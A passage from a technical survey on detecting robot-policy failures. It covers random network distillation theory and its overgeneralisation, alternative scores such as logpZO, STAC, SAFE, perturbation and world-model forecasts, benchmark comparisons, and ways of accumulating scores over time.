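Bayesian inference conditions a prior distribution over functions on the data, and the variance that remains at x is the posterior variance. Ordinary RND doesn't produce this variance because its error involves two different kernels. κ describes how the outputs of a random network covary before training, and Θ describes how training spreads corrections. The posterior formula uses a single kernel in both roles.

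Zanger and colleagues solve this by changing the target. The kernel Θ is the sum of a part that comes from the last layer's weights, which equals κ, and a part that comes from all earlier layers. The predictor's random start already supplies the first part. The new target supplies the second:

g̃(x) = ∇u₀(x) · ψ,

where u₀ is the predictor before training and ψ is a fresh set of random weights with the last layer's entries set to zero. The initial errors then have covariance Θ, and after training the variance of the error is

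Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x).

This is the exact posterior variance of an infinitely wide network with Θ as its prior. The first term is the prior variance at x, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. Each output's error is also an independent sample from the posterior, centred on zero, so adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives one plausible function. An alarm uses only the size of the error, so the main benefit would be a score with a clear interpretation. The drawback is that the target requires a derivative of the initial predictor at every evaluation.

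In a small experiment, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on ten points with three coordinates each and compared an ensemble of 512 networks with one RND model that had 512 outputs. On 5,000 test points, the average squared gap between ensemble variance and RND error fell sharply as the layers became wider, and so did the gap between the Bayesian versions of both. The experiment supports the algebra at finite width, but it didn't involve images or robots, and it didn't test whether either method detects novel inputs.

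### Where robot detectors depart from the theory

Finite networks learn features as they train, so their kernel changes. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the equivalence holds for such networks. These include the networks in RND-OE, the observation score of Römer and colleagues, even though they are wide by practical standards.

The theory also assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every step, takes infinitely small steps and continues until the error on the training data is gone. Under those conditions, the error along each pattern across the training inputs falls as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue (the kernel's strength along that pattern). A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn. The detector for PushChair gets only about 250 updates, so part of its score may come from unfinished training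 rather than ensemble disagreement. Robot detectors also use the Adam or AdamW optimiser, which doesn't follow the training path that the theory describes.

The distillation error also stops matching ensemble variance when the predictor and target have different architectures, as in RND-OE, where the predictor is deeper. The infinite-width formula for the error still applies, with the two networks' covariances added together, but the sum is no longer twice the variance of an ensemble of either network.

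If a pretrained encoder stays frozen, one can treat its embedding as the input and apply the theory to the networks above it. The score then corresponds to an ensemble whose members all share that encoder. Policies with separately trained encoders might disagree strongly about a scene, but the score would not capture any of that disagreement.

The training data for a robot alarm stay fixed, which satisfies one assumption that exploration agents violate. Even so, the ensemble result supports RND as a sensible kind of score more strongly than it supports the accuracy of any particular RND value.

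### Why a gap in the data can look familiar

Matching an ensemble is useful only where the ensemble itself is uncertain. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of ten networks on a one-dimensional regression problem whose data formed separate clusters. The networks agreed closely in the gaps between clusters, even though they had no data there. A related method that adds a fixed random network to each prediction failed in the same way, because the random network was nearly linear over the whole range. Replacing it with random waves preserved the uncertainty in the gaps.

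RND has the same weakness. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on points arranged in a ring. The score was high in some regions outside the ring but low in the empty centre, where it overlapped with the scores on the ring. They call this overgeneralisation. The predictor has training points on every side of the centre, and if the random target varies slowly across the ring, interpolating between those points gives nearly the target's output. Burda and colleagues raised the objection that the predictor could copy the target perfectly, but RND can miss novelty even if the copy is accurate over only one unfamiliar region.

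In Push-T, similarly, an action chunk halfway between the left and right routes runs into the block. A score that takes the action chunk as input might rate this chunk as familiar because it lies between two familiar groups. The ring experiment makes this plausible, but it used two-dimensional points, and real action chunks have far more dimensions in which they can look unusual.

### The cross-kernel residual variance

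Jeong and colleagues derive a formula for the score that the RND error approaches as the number of outputs grows, again for a very wide predictor:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − 2 A_x k(X, x) + A_x k(X, X) A_xᵀ.

Here k is the covariance of the target's outputs, and A_x contains the predictor's interpolation weights as before, except that a small constant λ now stabilises the inverse: A_x = Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + λI)⁻¹. The formula has three terms:

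- k(x, x) is the target's variance at x. It would be the whole score if the predictor always output zero.
- 2 A_x k(X, x) is the reduction for what the predictor gets right. It is large when the target's value at x correlates with its values at the training inputs that the predictor relies on.
- A_x k(X, X) A_xᵀ is the variance of the predictor's own output at x. It raises the score when the predictor extrapolates strongly, whether or not it is right.

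Jeong and colleagues call this quantity the cross-kernel residual variance because k belongs to the target while the weights come from the predictor's kernel. Zanger and colleagues' formula has the same three terms, but it adds the variance from the predictor's random initialization to k. Jeong and colleagues leave out that variance, so their formula doesn't have the factor of 2.

With a single training input and a target variance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 − 2ac + a², where a is the predictor's weight on the training input and c is the correlation between the target's values at the training and test inputs.

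| Input | a | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training input itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New input, slowly varying target | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Same new input, quickly varying target | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| New input that training barely affects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The predictor overgeneralises when the target varies slowly across inputs. Training it on one input also changes its output on others, and that change happens to be correct, so the score is low even on a novel input. With a target that varies quickly, the same change is wrong and the score is high.

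Jeong and colleagues also divide the error at the training inputs into patterns, the eigenvectors of the predictor's kernel. For each pattern, the remaining error is proportional to

(λ / (λ_i + λ))² × (variance of the target along pattern i),

where λ_i is the eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 keeps about 0.01% of its variance and one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 83%. A target with the same architecture as the predictor tends to vary mostly along patterns that the predictor learns easily, so little error survives. This is a useful guide to designing a target, but the proof covers only the training inputs and depends on λ. Standard RND training includes no such constant, and without it the error at the training inputs goes to zero along every pattern. The three-term formula is the result that applies to new inputs.

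### A target with an adjustable length scale

The repair that Jeong and colleagues propose replaces the random target network with random cosine waves, known as random Fourier features. Output j of the target is

g_j(x) = √2 cos(ω_j · x + b_j),

with each frequency in ω_j drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ and the phase b_j drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. The correlation between the target's values at two inputs is then exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)). It is 0.61 at distance ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. The designer can thus choose how far familiarity extends from each training example, which an ordinary random network leaves to its architecture.

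On two-dimensional test data, the Fourier target separated the data from nearby empty regions more clearly than a random network did. A small ℓ gave a sharp but noisy score, and a large ℓ blurred the boundary. Increasing the number of outputs from 4 to 64 raised the correlation between the measured score and the formula from about 0.65 to 0.97.

The main benchmarks come from reinforcement learning. In D4RL, an agent learns to control simulated walking bodies from recorded datasets, without further practice. An RND penalty discourages actions unlike the recorded ones. Over 18 datasets, the Fourier target had an average normalised score of 87.8, against 82.5 for ordinary RND and 85.9 for a version with several targets. On six maze datasets, the Fourier target averaged 76.6, ordinary RND 61.0 and the several-target version 76.0, while ReBRAC, a method without RND, averaged 76.9. Jeong and colleagues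 also used their novelty score as an exploration bonus for a simulated robot arm. Theirs was the only method tested to reach 80% success on a pushing task within the training budget.

These numbers measure how well an agent performs, not how often a score detects novelty. They also depend on tuning, because Jeong and colleagues chose ℓ and the penalty strength separately for each walking dataset. An engineer building an alarm without failure data has no comparable way to tune it. A later rule helps by setting ℓ as a fraction of r, the median distance between pairs of standardised training inputs. Setting ℓ = r/2 came close to the best tuned value on 10 of 17 datasets, and at least one of r/2, r/3 and r/5 did so on all 17. But choosing among the three values by detection rate would still require failed rollouts.

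A shorter length scale also makes the score more sensitive to noise. If q dimensions of the input carry only random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected correlation between the target's values for two observations of the same situation is (1 + 2σ²/ℓ²)^(−q/2). With 100 noisy dimensions and σ = 0.1, this correlation is 0.37 when ℓ = 1 but only 0.02 when ℓ = 0.5, so the target's values for two images of the same scene are almost unrelated. Familiar scenes would then score high, the calibrated threshold would have to rise, and the alarm might miss more failures. Jeong and colleagues suggest a longer length scale for the noisy dimensions, which works if the designer knows which ones they are.

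### Earlier diagnoses and repairs

Choi and Chung (2019) reported parts of this problem in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, well before the kernel analysis. They trained RND on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then blurred test images by discarding the finest components of each colour channel. Throughout training, RND scored the blurred images as more familiar than the sharp originals. It also did poorly on new images that were simpler than the training set. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it flagged 76.2% of photographs from LSUN, a set of scenes, but only 0.8% of SVHN, a set of house numbers, where flagging at random would have caught 5%.

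Choi and Chung fix this by adding a second frozen target. The predictor is trained to match the first target on the original images and the second on blurred copies. The score uses only the first target, so a blurred image produces a large error. Detection of the house numbers rose to 96.9%. Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using examples of the novel images, but a version with four blur levels chosen without such examples still detected 94.1%. A robot alarm that ran ordinary RND on raw camera images might also produce a low error when the lens is fogged, and so miss the problem.

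*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) proves that uncertainty estimates from random target networks never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate. The score at the centre of the ring can still be low. If functions drawn from the prior are so smooth that their values on the ring determine the value at the centre, the Bayesian method's uncertainty is low there too. The guarantee holds even when the prior is unsuitable for detecting gaps.

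Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) concluded that RND could not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough for offline reinforcement learning. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the central experiment and got the opposite result. RND distinguished a simulated walker's recorded actions from random actions and from noisy copies of the recorded ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, so it may have been unable to fit the familiar data. They couldn't confirm this because the earlier paper didn't list its final settings.

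Nikulin and colleagues instead attributed the difficulty to training the agent, which has to learn actions that reduce the RND penalty. Gradient descent failed to find these actions when the target received the state and action side by side. It succeeded when the state rescaled and shifted the target's hidden activations, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). They also changed the predictor so that its first layer multiplies state and action features together. On six datasets, the average score was 99.9 with this predictor and 89.6 with one that received the two side by side.

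An alarm doesn't have to minimise the score, so the gradient problem doesn't carry over, but the reported effect of network size might. When the inputs were state vectors instead of images, a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs. RND-OE also takes vectors and has a predictor larger than its target. Comparing it with a version whose two networks are the same size would show whether the extra layers make it miss some unfamiliar inputs.

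*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses several targets to make the exploration bonus more precise. At each training step, the predictor learns to copy one of N frozen targets, chosen at random. Where it has seen n similar examples, its output resembles the average of n randomly chosen targets, and its typical distance from the mean of all N targets shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The score combines an estimate of n with the ordinary error against the mean target. Jeong and colleagues tested the method with ten targets on two-dimensional data. It separated distinct clusters better than ordinary RND but didn't reliably detect the interior of a ring or the space between the arms of a spiral. It also needed 70,752 weights, compared with 17,024 for ordinary RND.

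None of these repairs has been shown to improve a robot alarm. Their tests cover image datasets, video games and simulated control, and where a robot arm appears, the score is used as a reward for exploration. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both use ordinary RND in their alarms, with one random network as the target. A useful test would compute the ordinary and repaired scores on the same recorded rollouts and recalibrate the threshold for each score. Successful rollouts also pass through gaps in the training data, so a repair that raises scores in every gap could raise them equally for successful and failed rollouts and leave the alarm no better.

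### What the encoder discards

No change to the target or predictor can restore information that the encoder has removed. More often, the encoder shrinks a difference without removing it. Suppose a cup next to the peg moves the embedding by only a tenth of the target's length scale ℓ, so that the target's values with and without the cup have a correlation of 0.995. If the scene without the cup is in the training data and the predictor gives it a weight of 1, the formula yields a score of 1 − 2 × 0.995 + 1 = 0.01, compared with about 1 for an unrelated scene. Ordinary variation between successful rollouts could easily hide such a small rise. A shorter ℓ would make the rise larger, but it would also amplify every other small change in the embedding.

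Features from a network pretrained on other data may preserve more of the scene. Jeong and colleagues note that such features help when the differences they ignore are also irrelevant to the task, but that designers can't adjust them for novelty detection as they can adjust ℓ. Adding the action chunk to the input doesn't solve the problem either. The policy computes its actions from the same embedding and random noise, so they add no information about the cup. To detect the cup, the alarm would need an input that bypasses the policy's encoder, such as features from a second encoder or readings from a separate sensor.

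## Other scores and how they compare with random network distillation

An alarm can use other scores instead of RND. Some measure the novelty of the same observation embedding in other ways, so they also miss whatever the encoder discards. Others measure how consistent the policy's plans are, or come from a classifier trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Labelled failures often improve accuracy, but one of the main reasons to use a novelty score is to avoid having to collect them.

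### Mapping observations to noise

Xu and colleagues designed a score called logpZO for their FAIL-Detect framework. It uses a flow model like the one inside a flow-matching policy, except that this flow runs from observations to noise:

1. Take observation embeddings O from successful demonstrations and random noise vectors Z. Blend them as O + s(Z − O) for s between 0 and 1, and train a network f to predict the direction Z − O from the blend and s.
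2. For a new observation O, estimate the corresponding noise in a single step from s = 0: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length ‖Ẑ‖² as the score.

Under a standard normal distribution, the log-density of a vector is a constant minus half its squared length, so longer vectors have lower density. Xu and colleagues argue that familiar observations should land among ordinary noise samples and unfamiliar ones farther from the origin.

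Because it takes only one step, the score is similar to RND. At s = 0 the blend is the observation itself. If the noise Z is independent of the observation O, as in standard flow matching, the best prediction of Z − O is its average, −O. A well-trained network therefore outputs roughly −O for familiar observations, which puts Ẑ near zero, and the score is the network's error in predicting −O. RND also uses a network's prediction error as its score, but the target is a random function of the observation instead of −O.

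Suppose the embedding O is a single number. For a familiar O = 3, the network outputs −3 and the score is 0. For an unfamiliar O = 10, it might output −4, which gives a score of 36. If the network learned to negate every possible input, the score would always be zero, so the perfect-copy objection to RND applies here too. Unlike RND's target, −O grows in magnitude with the input, so the same relative error produces a larger score for an extreme embedding.

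Like RND-OE, logpZO uses only the observation. Xu and colleagues also tested a related, more direct score, lopO, which estimates the density of the observation itself. Computing this density requires tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the whole path to the noise, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions.

### Distance to cluster centres

PCA-kmeans requires no new neural network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary most and discards the rest. The k-means algorithm then groups the compressed embeddings into 64 clusters, and the score for a new observation is its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Xu and colleagues took the method from an earlier system for monitoring fleets of robots. They left out that system's failure classifier because it needs failed rollouts for training.

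A distance score can detect some gaps that RND misses. In the ring experiment, RND gave low scores to the empty middle. Cluster centres spread around the ring would all be about one radius from the middle, so its distance score would be high. But with a single cluster, the centre would fall in the middle of the ring, which would then get the lowest score.

PCA can also remove the information an alarm needs, because it is likely to discard a feature that hardly varied in the demonstrations. A person's hand appearing for the first time might change only such a feature, and the distance would then stay the same.

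### Comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposed STAC, which measures how much a policy's planned actions change when it replans. It applies to policies that generate action chunks. If a chunk covers 16 steps and the robot executes the first eight before replanning, the old and new chunks both contain actions for the next eight steps. STAC samples a batch of chunks at each decision, measures the statistical distance between consecutive batches over the shared steps, and sums these distances from the start of the rollout.

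Comparing a single pair of chunks is unreliable because a policy with two valid routes may pick a different one each time. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one distance that compares batches instead. Its square is the average similarity within the first batch, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. In Push-T, for example, where the policy can go left or right, two chunks could have a similarity of 1 if they take the same route and 0 otherwise.

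| Earlier batch | Later batch | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The second row shows the erratic behaviour that STAC should detect. The third row shows a harmless commitment to one route, which also raises the score. Calibrating on successful rollouts accounts for such commitments if they are common in those rollouts.

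STAC needs no failed rollouts, but it can't detect failures in which the robot doesn't move erratically, because the policy's successive plans may agree perfectly. Agia and colleagues therefore ran a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images or video) alongside STAC to judge whether the robot was making progress. GPT-4o, one such model, took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which they considered acceptable for failures that develop slowly.

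### The FAIL-Detect comparison

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, all learned from successes alone. Besides RND, logpZO, lopO, PCA-kmeans and STAC, they tested two networks that estimate their own uncertainty, a measure of how sharply a flow's path curves, and a measure of how smooth the planned motion is. They used the same type of time-varying threshold for every score except STAC.

The four simulated tasks were Square, Can, Transport (two arms pass a hammer from one shelf to another) and Toolhang (a robot assembles a frame from several parts). Each task had a familiar condition and one in which the camera moved up 10 cm, after step 50 of the rollout in most tasks and after step 15 in Can. In the physical tasks, two robot arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The researchers made these tasks harder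 by pulling the towel after the first fold, by starting with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or by replacing the wiping towel with a green one.

For the flow-matching policy, each simulated task had 1,000 test rollouts in the familiar condition and 2,000 with the camera shift. The diffusion policy was slower to run and had 125 and 250 rollouts per task in those conditions. Each hardware test used 20 or 50 rollouts. The permitted false-alarm rate was α = 0.05 throughout. Thresholds were based on 747 to 989 successful rollouts for each simulated task under the flow-matching policy, but no more than 30 for each hardware test.

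The main simulation results come from the flow-matching policy. Two accuracy measures on four tasks in two conditions give 16 comparisons, and the hardware tests give 12.

| Score | Top three, simulation | First, simulation | Top three, hardware | First, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 | 9 of 12 | 7 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 | 8 of 12 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
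| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 | 7 of 12 | 1 |

The paper reports nine first places for logpZO in a figure caption but ten in the main text. STAC came first four times and RND twice, so if nine is correct, another score won the remaining one of the 16 comparisons. logpZO leads either way. RND rarely came first, but it finished in the top three ten times, which is a strong result because each score would do so only about five times if all nine were equally good.

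logpZO also detected failures sooner. It was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight simulated settings, compared with three for RND. Both usually raised the alarm before a typical successful rollout would have ended.

#### How far the rankings can be trusted

The 16 comparisons are not independent, because both accuracy measures come from the same detection rate and true-negative rate. One is balanced accuracy. The other, weighted accuracy, is

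β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR,

where β is the share of rollouts that succeeded. Xu and colleagues describe it as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures, but the formula gives the larger weight to the rarer outcome. In Can under familiar conditions, 98% of rollouts succeeded, so the detection rate carried 98% of the weight. An alarm that flagged every rollout would have a weighted accuracy of 0.98 and a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO did especially well on weighted accuracy, whereas RND achieved a better balance between failures and successes. Part of logpZO's lead therefore comes from a measure that hardly penalises false alarms when most rollouts succeed.

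STAC was also at a disadvantage because it kept its original constant threshold, which is separate from its score. When the researchers gave it a time-varying threshold, its weighted accuracy on Square rose from 0.38 to 0.76.

Xu and colleagues summarise the results with an "average best" balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. This figure averages the accuracy of the best score on each task. For example, if score A reaches 80% on one task and 60% on another, while score B reaches 65% and 75%, each averages 70%, but the average best is 77.5%. An engineer would need failed rollouts to know which score to choose for each task, so one score fixed in advance would probably do worse than these figures.

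The rankings also don't show which inputs the scores depend on. Xu and colleagues observed that learned scores, including RND and others, sometimes follow simple robot state more than the images. They suggest that networks designed to make fuller use of the images might improve detection.

### Classifiers on a policy's hidden states

Each policy in that comparison performed one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger policy that follows written instructions and can attempt many tasks. It is built on a network pretrained on images and text. Novelty is a less reliable sign of failure for a VLA because users will often give it new instructions that it can carry out.

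*SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier on the VLA's hidden state, the vector in its final layer just before it produces an action. Plots of these vectors for one VLA showed that failures from different tasks fell in the same region. In one rollout, the hidden state moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. The classifier trains on successful and failed rollouts. People label only the outcome of each rollout, not when it went wrong, and every step gets that label. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, and another uses a recurrent network (LSTM) that retains information from earlier steps.

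The main measure in *SAFE* is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. It needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5. On simulated tasks absent from training, *SAFE*'s step-by-step version averaged 0.78, logpZO 0.71, RND 0.66 and PCA-kmeans 0.58. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the novelty scores failure data too. For RND, they trained one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the failure model's error from the success model's.

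Giving every step the outcome label teaches the classifier to treat correct steps in a failed rollout as part of the failure, such as a correct grasp of a carrot that the robot later drops beside the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of labels but trains the scores to meet two other conditions. The highest score in a failed rollout must exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin. Within a failed rollout, the average score after the sharpest rise must also exceed the average before it by a margin.

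For instance, suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, a successful one peaks at 0.3, and the margins are 1 and 0.5. The first condition gives a loss of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The scores rise most sharply at the third step, where the average goes from 0.15 over the first two steps to 0.85 over the last two. This difference of 0.7 exceeds the second margin, so the second loss is zero.

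When Park and colleagues labelled every step by the outcome instead, balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points with OpenVLA, a VLA that outputs actions as discrete tokens, and by 18.6 with π0, a VLA that uses flow matching. Their full method also outperformed SAFE on unseen tasks in every test they reported. But a robot may fail at an unseen task in a familiar way, such as by missing a grasp, so these tests don't show that the classifiers would recognise a new kind of failure.

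### Perturbing the policy

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure how much a policy's actions change when they slightly alter its weights. They replace selected weight matrices W with

W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where d is the size of the layer's input, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. Because A and B are narrow, the method has far fewer random numbers to draw and store than if it changed every weight independently. The original policy and four altered copies each produce an action chunk from the same observation and the same starting noise. The score is the variance among the five chunks, averaged over the last five decisions. The robot executes only the original policy's actions.

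This score perturbs the weights and keeps the noise fixed, while ordinary repeated sampling does the reverse. Repeated sampling can produce a large spread when the policy has several good actions. In the theory of very wide networks, RND estimates disagreement between networks without using information about the task the policy learned. Perturbation measures disagreement about the action itself, so the score could in principle rise in a familiar scene where the policy learned its action poorly.

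Calculating the score requires no labelled failures, but Lee and Har used some to tune it. They chose σ by how well the score separated successes from failures, using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts for the physical robot. On that robot, ROC-AUC was 0.75 at σ = 0.1 but 0.40, worse than chance, at σ = 0.3.

Lee and Har tested the method on 6,000 simulated rollouts with changes to object positions, surroundings or object appearance. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.76 for perturbation, 0.71 for both repeated sampling and the entropy of sampled action chunks, 0.63 for RND and 0.57 for PCA-kmeans. RND did better than perturbation, 0.91 to 0.83, on a physical robot that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was tested with a black cup. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely related to failure when a robot performs only one task in a constrained setting. That would favour RND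 for specialised policies, although the physical test had only 50 rollouts.

### Forecasts from a world model

A world model predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The obvious score is the difference between the predicted and actual next observations. For example, the score should be high if the model predicted that a nut would rise with the gripper but the nut is still on the table.

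*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes a failure score from a sequence of forecasts, without subtracting any forecast from the outcome. Its world model takes recent images and the policy's next action chunk and predicts a vector that describes the future scene. A second network takes the sequence of predicted vectors and outputs the score. Later forecasts start from later images, so this network can learn which sequences tend to end in failure, but it needs rollouts labelled as successes or failures for training.

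The order of the forecasts appears to matter. On physical robots, a version of the second network that scored each step separately had a ROC-AUC of 0.50 to 0.59, while a transformer that used the whole sequence had 0.79 to 0.93. RND did slightly better than the transformer with one of the four policies, with 0.82 compared to the transformer's 0.79.

Foresight had its clearest advantage in long household tasks such as cooking hot dogs, where a successful rollout took 8,557 simulation steps on average. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for SAFE, 0.54 for RND and 0.60 for Gauge, a world-model detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on successes only. They chose α separately for each method to maximise balanced accuracy across the cross-validation folds, which requires failed rollouts even for RND. All these figures are therefore probably somewhat higher than an engineer would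 get by fixing α in advance.

### Computing cost

Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics processor can generate many samples in parallel. But Xu and colleagues found that even with parallel sampling, STAC took 1.45 seconds per decision, making it 36 times slower than logpZO on Square and 44 times slower on Transport.

Drawing fewer samples is faster but gives a noisier estimate. In *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and another VLA 2.2 times slower. A simplified STAC that compared just one chunk with the next had a higher ROC-AUC than the ten-sample version in five of six tests.

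Classifiers on hidden states take much less compute because the VLA already produces their input. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision. Park and colleagues measured about one millisecond for their classifier and 2.3 seconds for a vision-language model that monitored video. Perturbation with five versions of the policy requires five passes through a large network. Zhang and colleagues name the delay from running a world model as a main limitation of Foresight.

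### RND across policies and tasks

RND's accuracy varies so much between these studies that no single figure describes it.

| Test | Measure | RND | Newer score | Use of failed rollouts by the newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, unseen | ROC-AUC | 0.66 | SAFE, 0.78 | Training |
| Simulated tasks with OpenVLA, unseen | Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | Hide-and-Seek, 0.83 | Training |
| Physical kitchen tasks, unseen | Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | Hide-and-Seek, 0.97 | Training |
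| Simulated tasks with altered scenes | Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | Perturbation, 0.76 | Tuning |
| Physical cup task, new cup | Balanced accuracy | 0.91 | Perturbation, 0.83 | Tuning |
| Long household tasks, simulated | Balanced accuracy | 0.54 | Foresight, 0.78 | Training and choice of α |

In five of the six rows, the newer score beats RND in a test that its designers ran. They had more reason to tune their method than RND, and in most cases their method learned from failures. RND also used failure data in the first three rows, through the two-model version from *SAFE* or a similar extension. The table therefore shows that RND is often a weak choice for general-purpose policies when labelled failures are available, but it gives less evidence about which score to use without them.

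The embedding seems to matter as much as the task. With OpenVLA, RND was close to chance in both *SAFE* and Park and colleagues' tests, even on tasks the detector had trained on. With a different VLA on the same set of tasks, RND's ROC-AUC in *SAFE* was 0.89 on training tasks and 0.82 on unseen ones. An engineer who changes the policy can't assume that RND will stay as accurate.

It is still unclear whether logpZO is better than RND. In *SAFE*, which shares two authors with FAIL-Detect, logpZO had the higher ROC-AUC in all eight comparisons. Park and colleagues, who were not involved in either, found that it had the higher balanced accuracy in nine of ten tests. But both scores used failure data in those studies. When Zhang and colleagues trained RND and a FAIL-Detect baseline on successes alone, RND had the higher ROC-AUC in five of seven tests, tied in one and had the lower in one. Their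 RND received the policy's actions as well as its hidden state, while the baseline received only the hidden state, so the extra input may explain the difference.

Simple distances also did better in later work than PCA-kmeans did for Xu and colleagues. *SAFE* tested a score that takes the average distance from a hidden state to its few nearest neighbours among stored successes, measured by the angle between vectors, and subtracts the distance to stored failures. Its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 0.74, higher than that of both RND and logpZO. An engineer without failures could still use the distance to successes alone, which would be a useful baseline because it has no network to train and no random initialization.

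## Combining scores over time and across signals

A single high score is weak evidence that a rollout will fail, because policies often recover after one odd image. A detector can use more evidence by adding up scores over several decision points, or by combining scores that measure different things. How the scores are combined affects how often the alarm fires as much as the choice of score does.

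### Current score, window or running sum

Suppose a detector scores ten steps, and a score of 1 is normal. The image at step 3 looks strange but is harmless. From step 7 onward, the robot is in real trouble.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the last three | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
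| Sum since the start | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

The spike is higher than the sustained rise, so any threshold on the current score that detects the rise also triggers an alarm on the spike. A threshold of 8 on the sum of the last three scores detects only the rise. The spike brings the sum to at most 7, while the rise brings it to 9 at step 9, two steps after the trouble began.

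A threshold of 15 on the sum since the start gives an alarm at step 8. This is one step earlier than with the window, partly because the sum still includes the spike from step 3. However, a rollout that scored 1 at every step would also pass 15, giving a false alarm at step 16.

Agia and colleagues sum their STAC scores, which measure how much successive plans disagree, from the start of each rollout. They do this because the sum can reveal scores that stay slightly too high, as when a robot jitters, and brief disagreements that happen more often than usual. They set the threshold from the final sums of successful rollouts. Because the scores are never negative, a rollout's final sum is also its highest, so this threshold covers the whole rollout.

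For the same reason, the sum can only grow as a rollout gets longer. On Square, a typical success takes about 19 decision points and the time limit allows 50, so a failed rollout with ordinary scores would end with a sum about 2.6 times that of a typical success. An alarm based on the sum would correctly flag this failure, but so would a timer, and the alarm would also flag a slow success.

A CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) keeps a memory of past scores without this steady growth. It subtracts an allowance k at every step and never falls below zero:

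C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + s_t − k).

With k = 2, the spike in the example raises C to 3, and C falls back to 0 by step 6. The sustained rise then takes C to 4 at step 10. Normal scores of 1 add nothing, however long the rollout lasts. *CUSP* (2026), an alarm system for off-road vehicles, standardises its scores against normal driving and then applies this rule. The designer has to choose k carefully, because a CUSUM never responds to scores that rise but stay below k.

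### Window length in FIPER

FIPER, the failure predictor that contains the observation score RND-OE, adds up its scores over sliding windows. In the first of two comparisons testing this choice, Römer and colleagues ran STAC, RND-OE and FIPER with either a sliding window of 5, 15 or 25 decision points or a sum from the start, always with a constant threshold. Summing from the start could increase accuracy, but the alarms came much later. Because summing from the start worked much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes, they concluded that it detected failures mainly by their length.

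The second comparison tested FIPER and logpZO, the score that maps observations to noise, using windows of 1, 5 and 15 decision points and a separate threshold for each step. With a window of 1, the detectors flagged most of the successful rollouts and raised alarms only slightly earlier than with longer windows.

The type of threshold probably explains part of this result. If every step has its own false-alarm rate, a successful rollout has a new chance to trigger a false alarm at each step. Two neighbouring sums over 15 steps share 14 of their terms, so they tend to cross their thresholds together, which leaves fewer separate chances for a false alarm.

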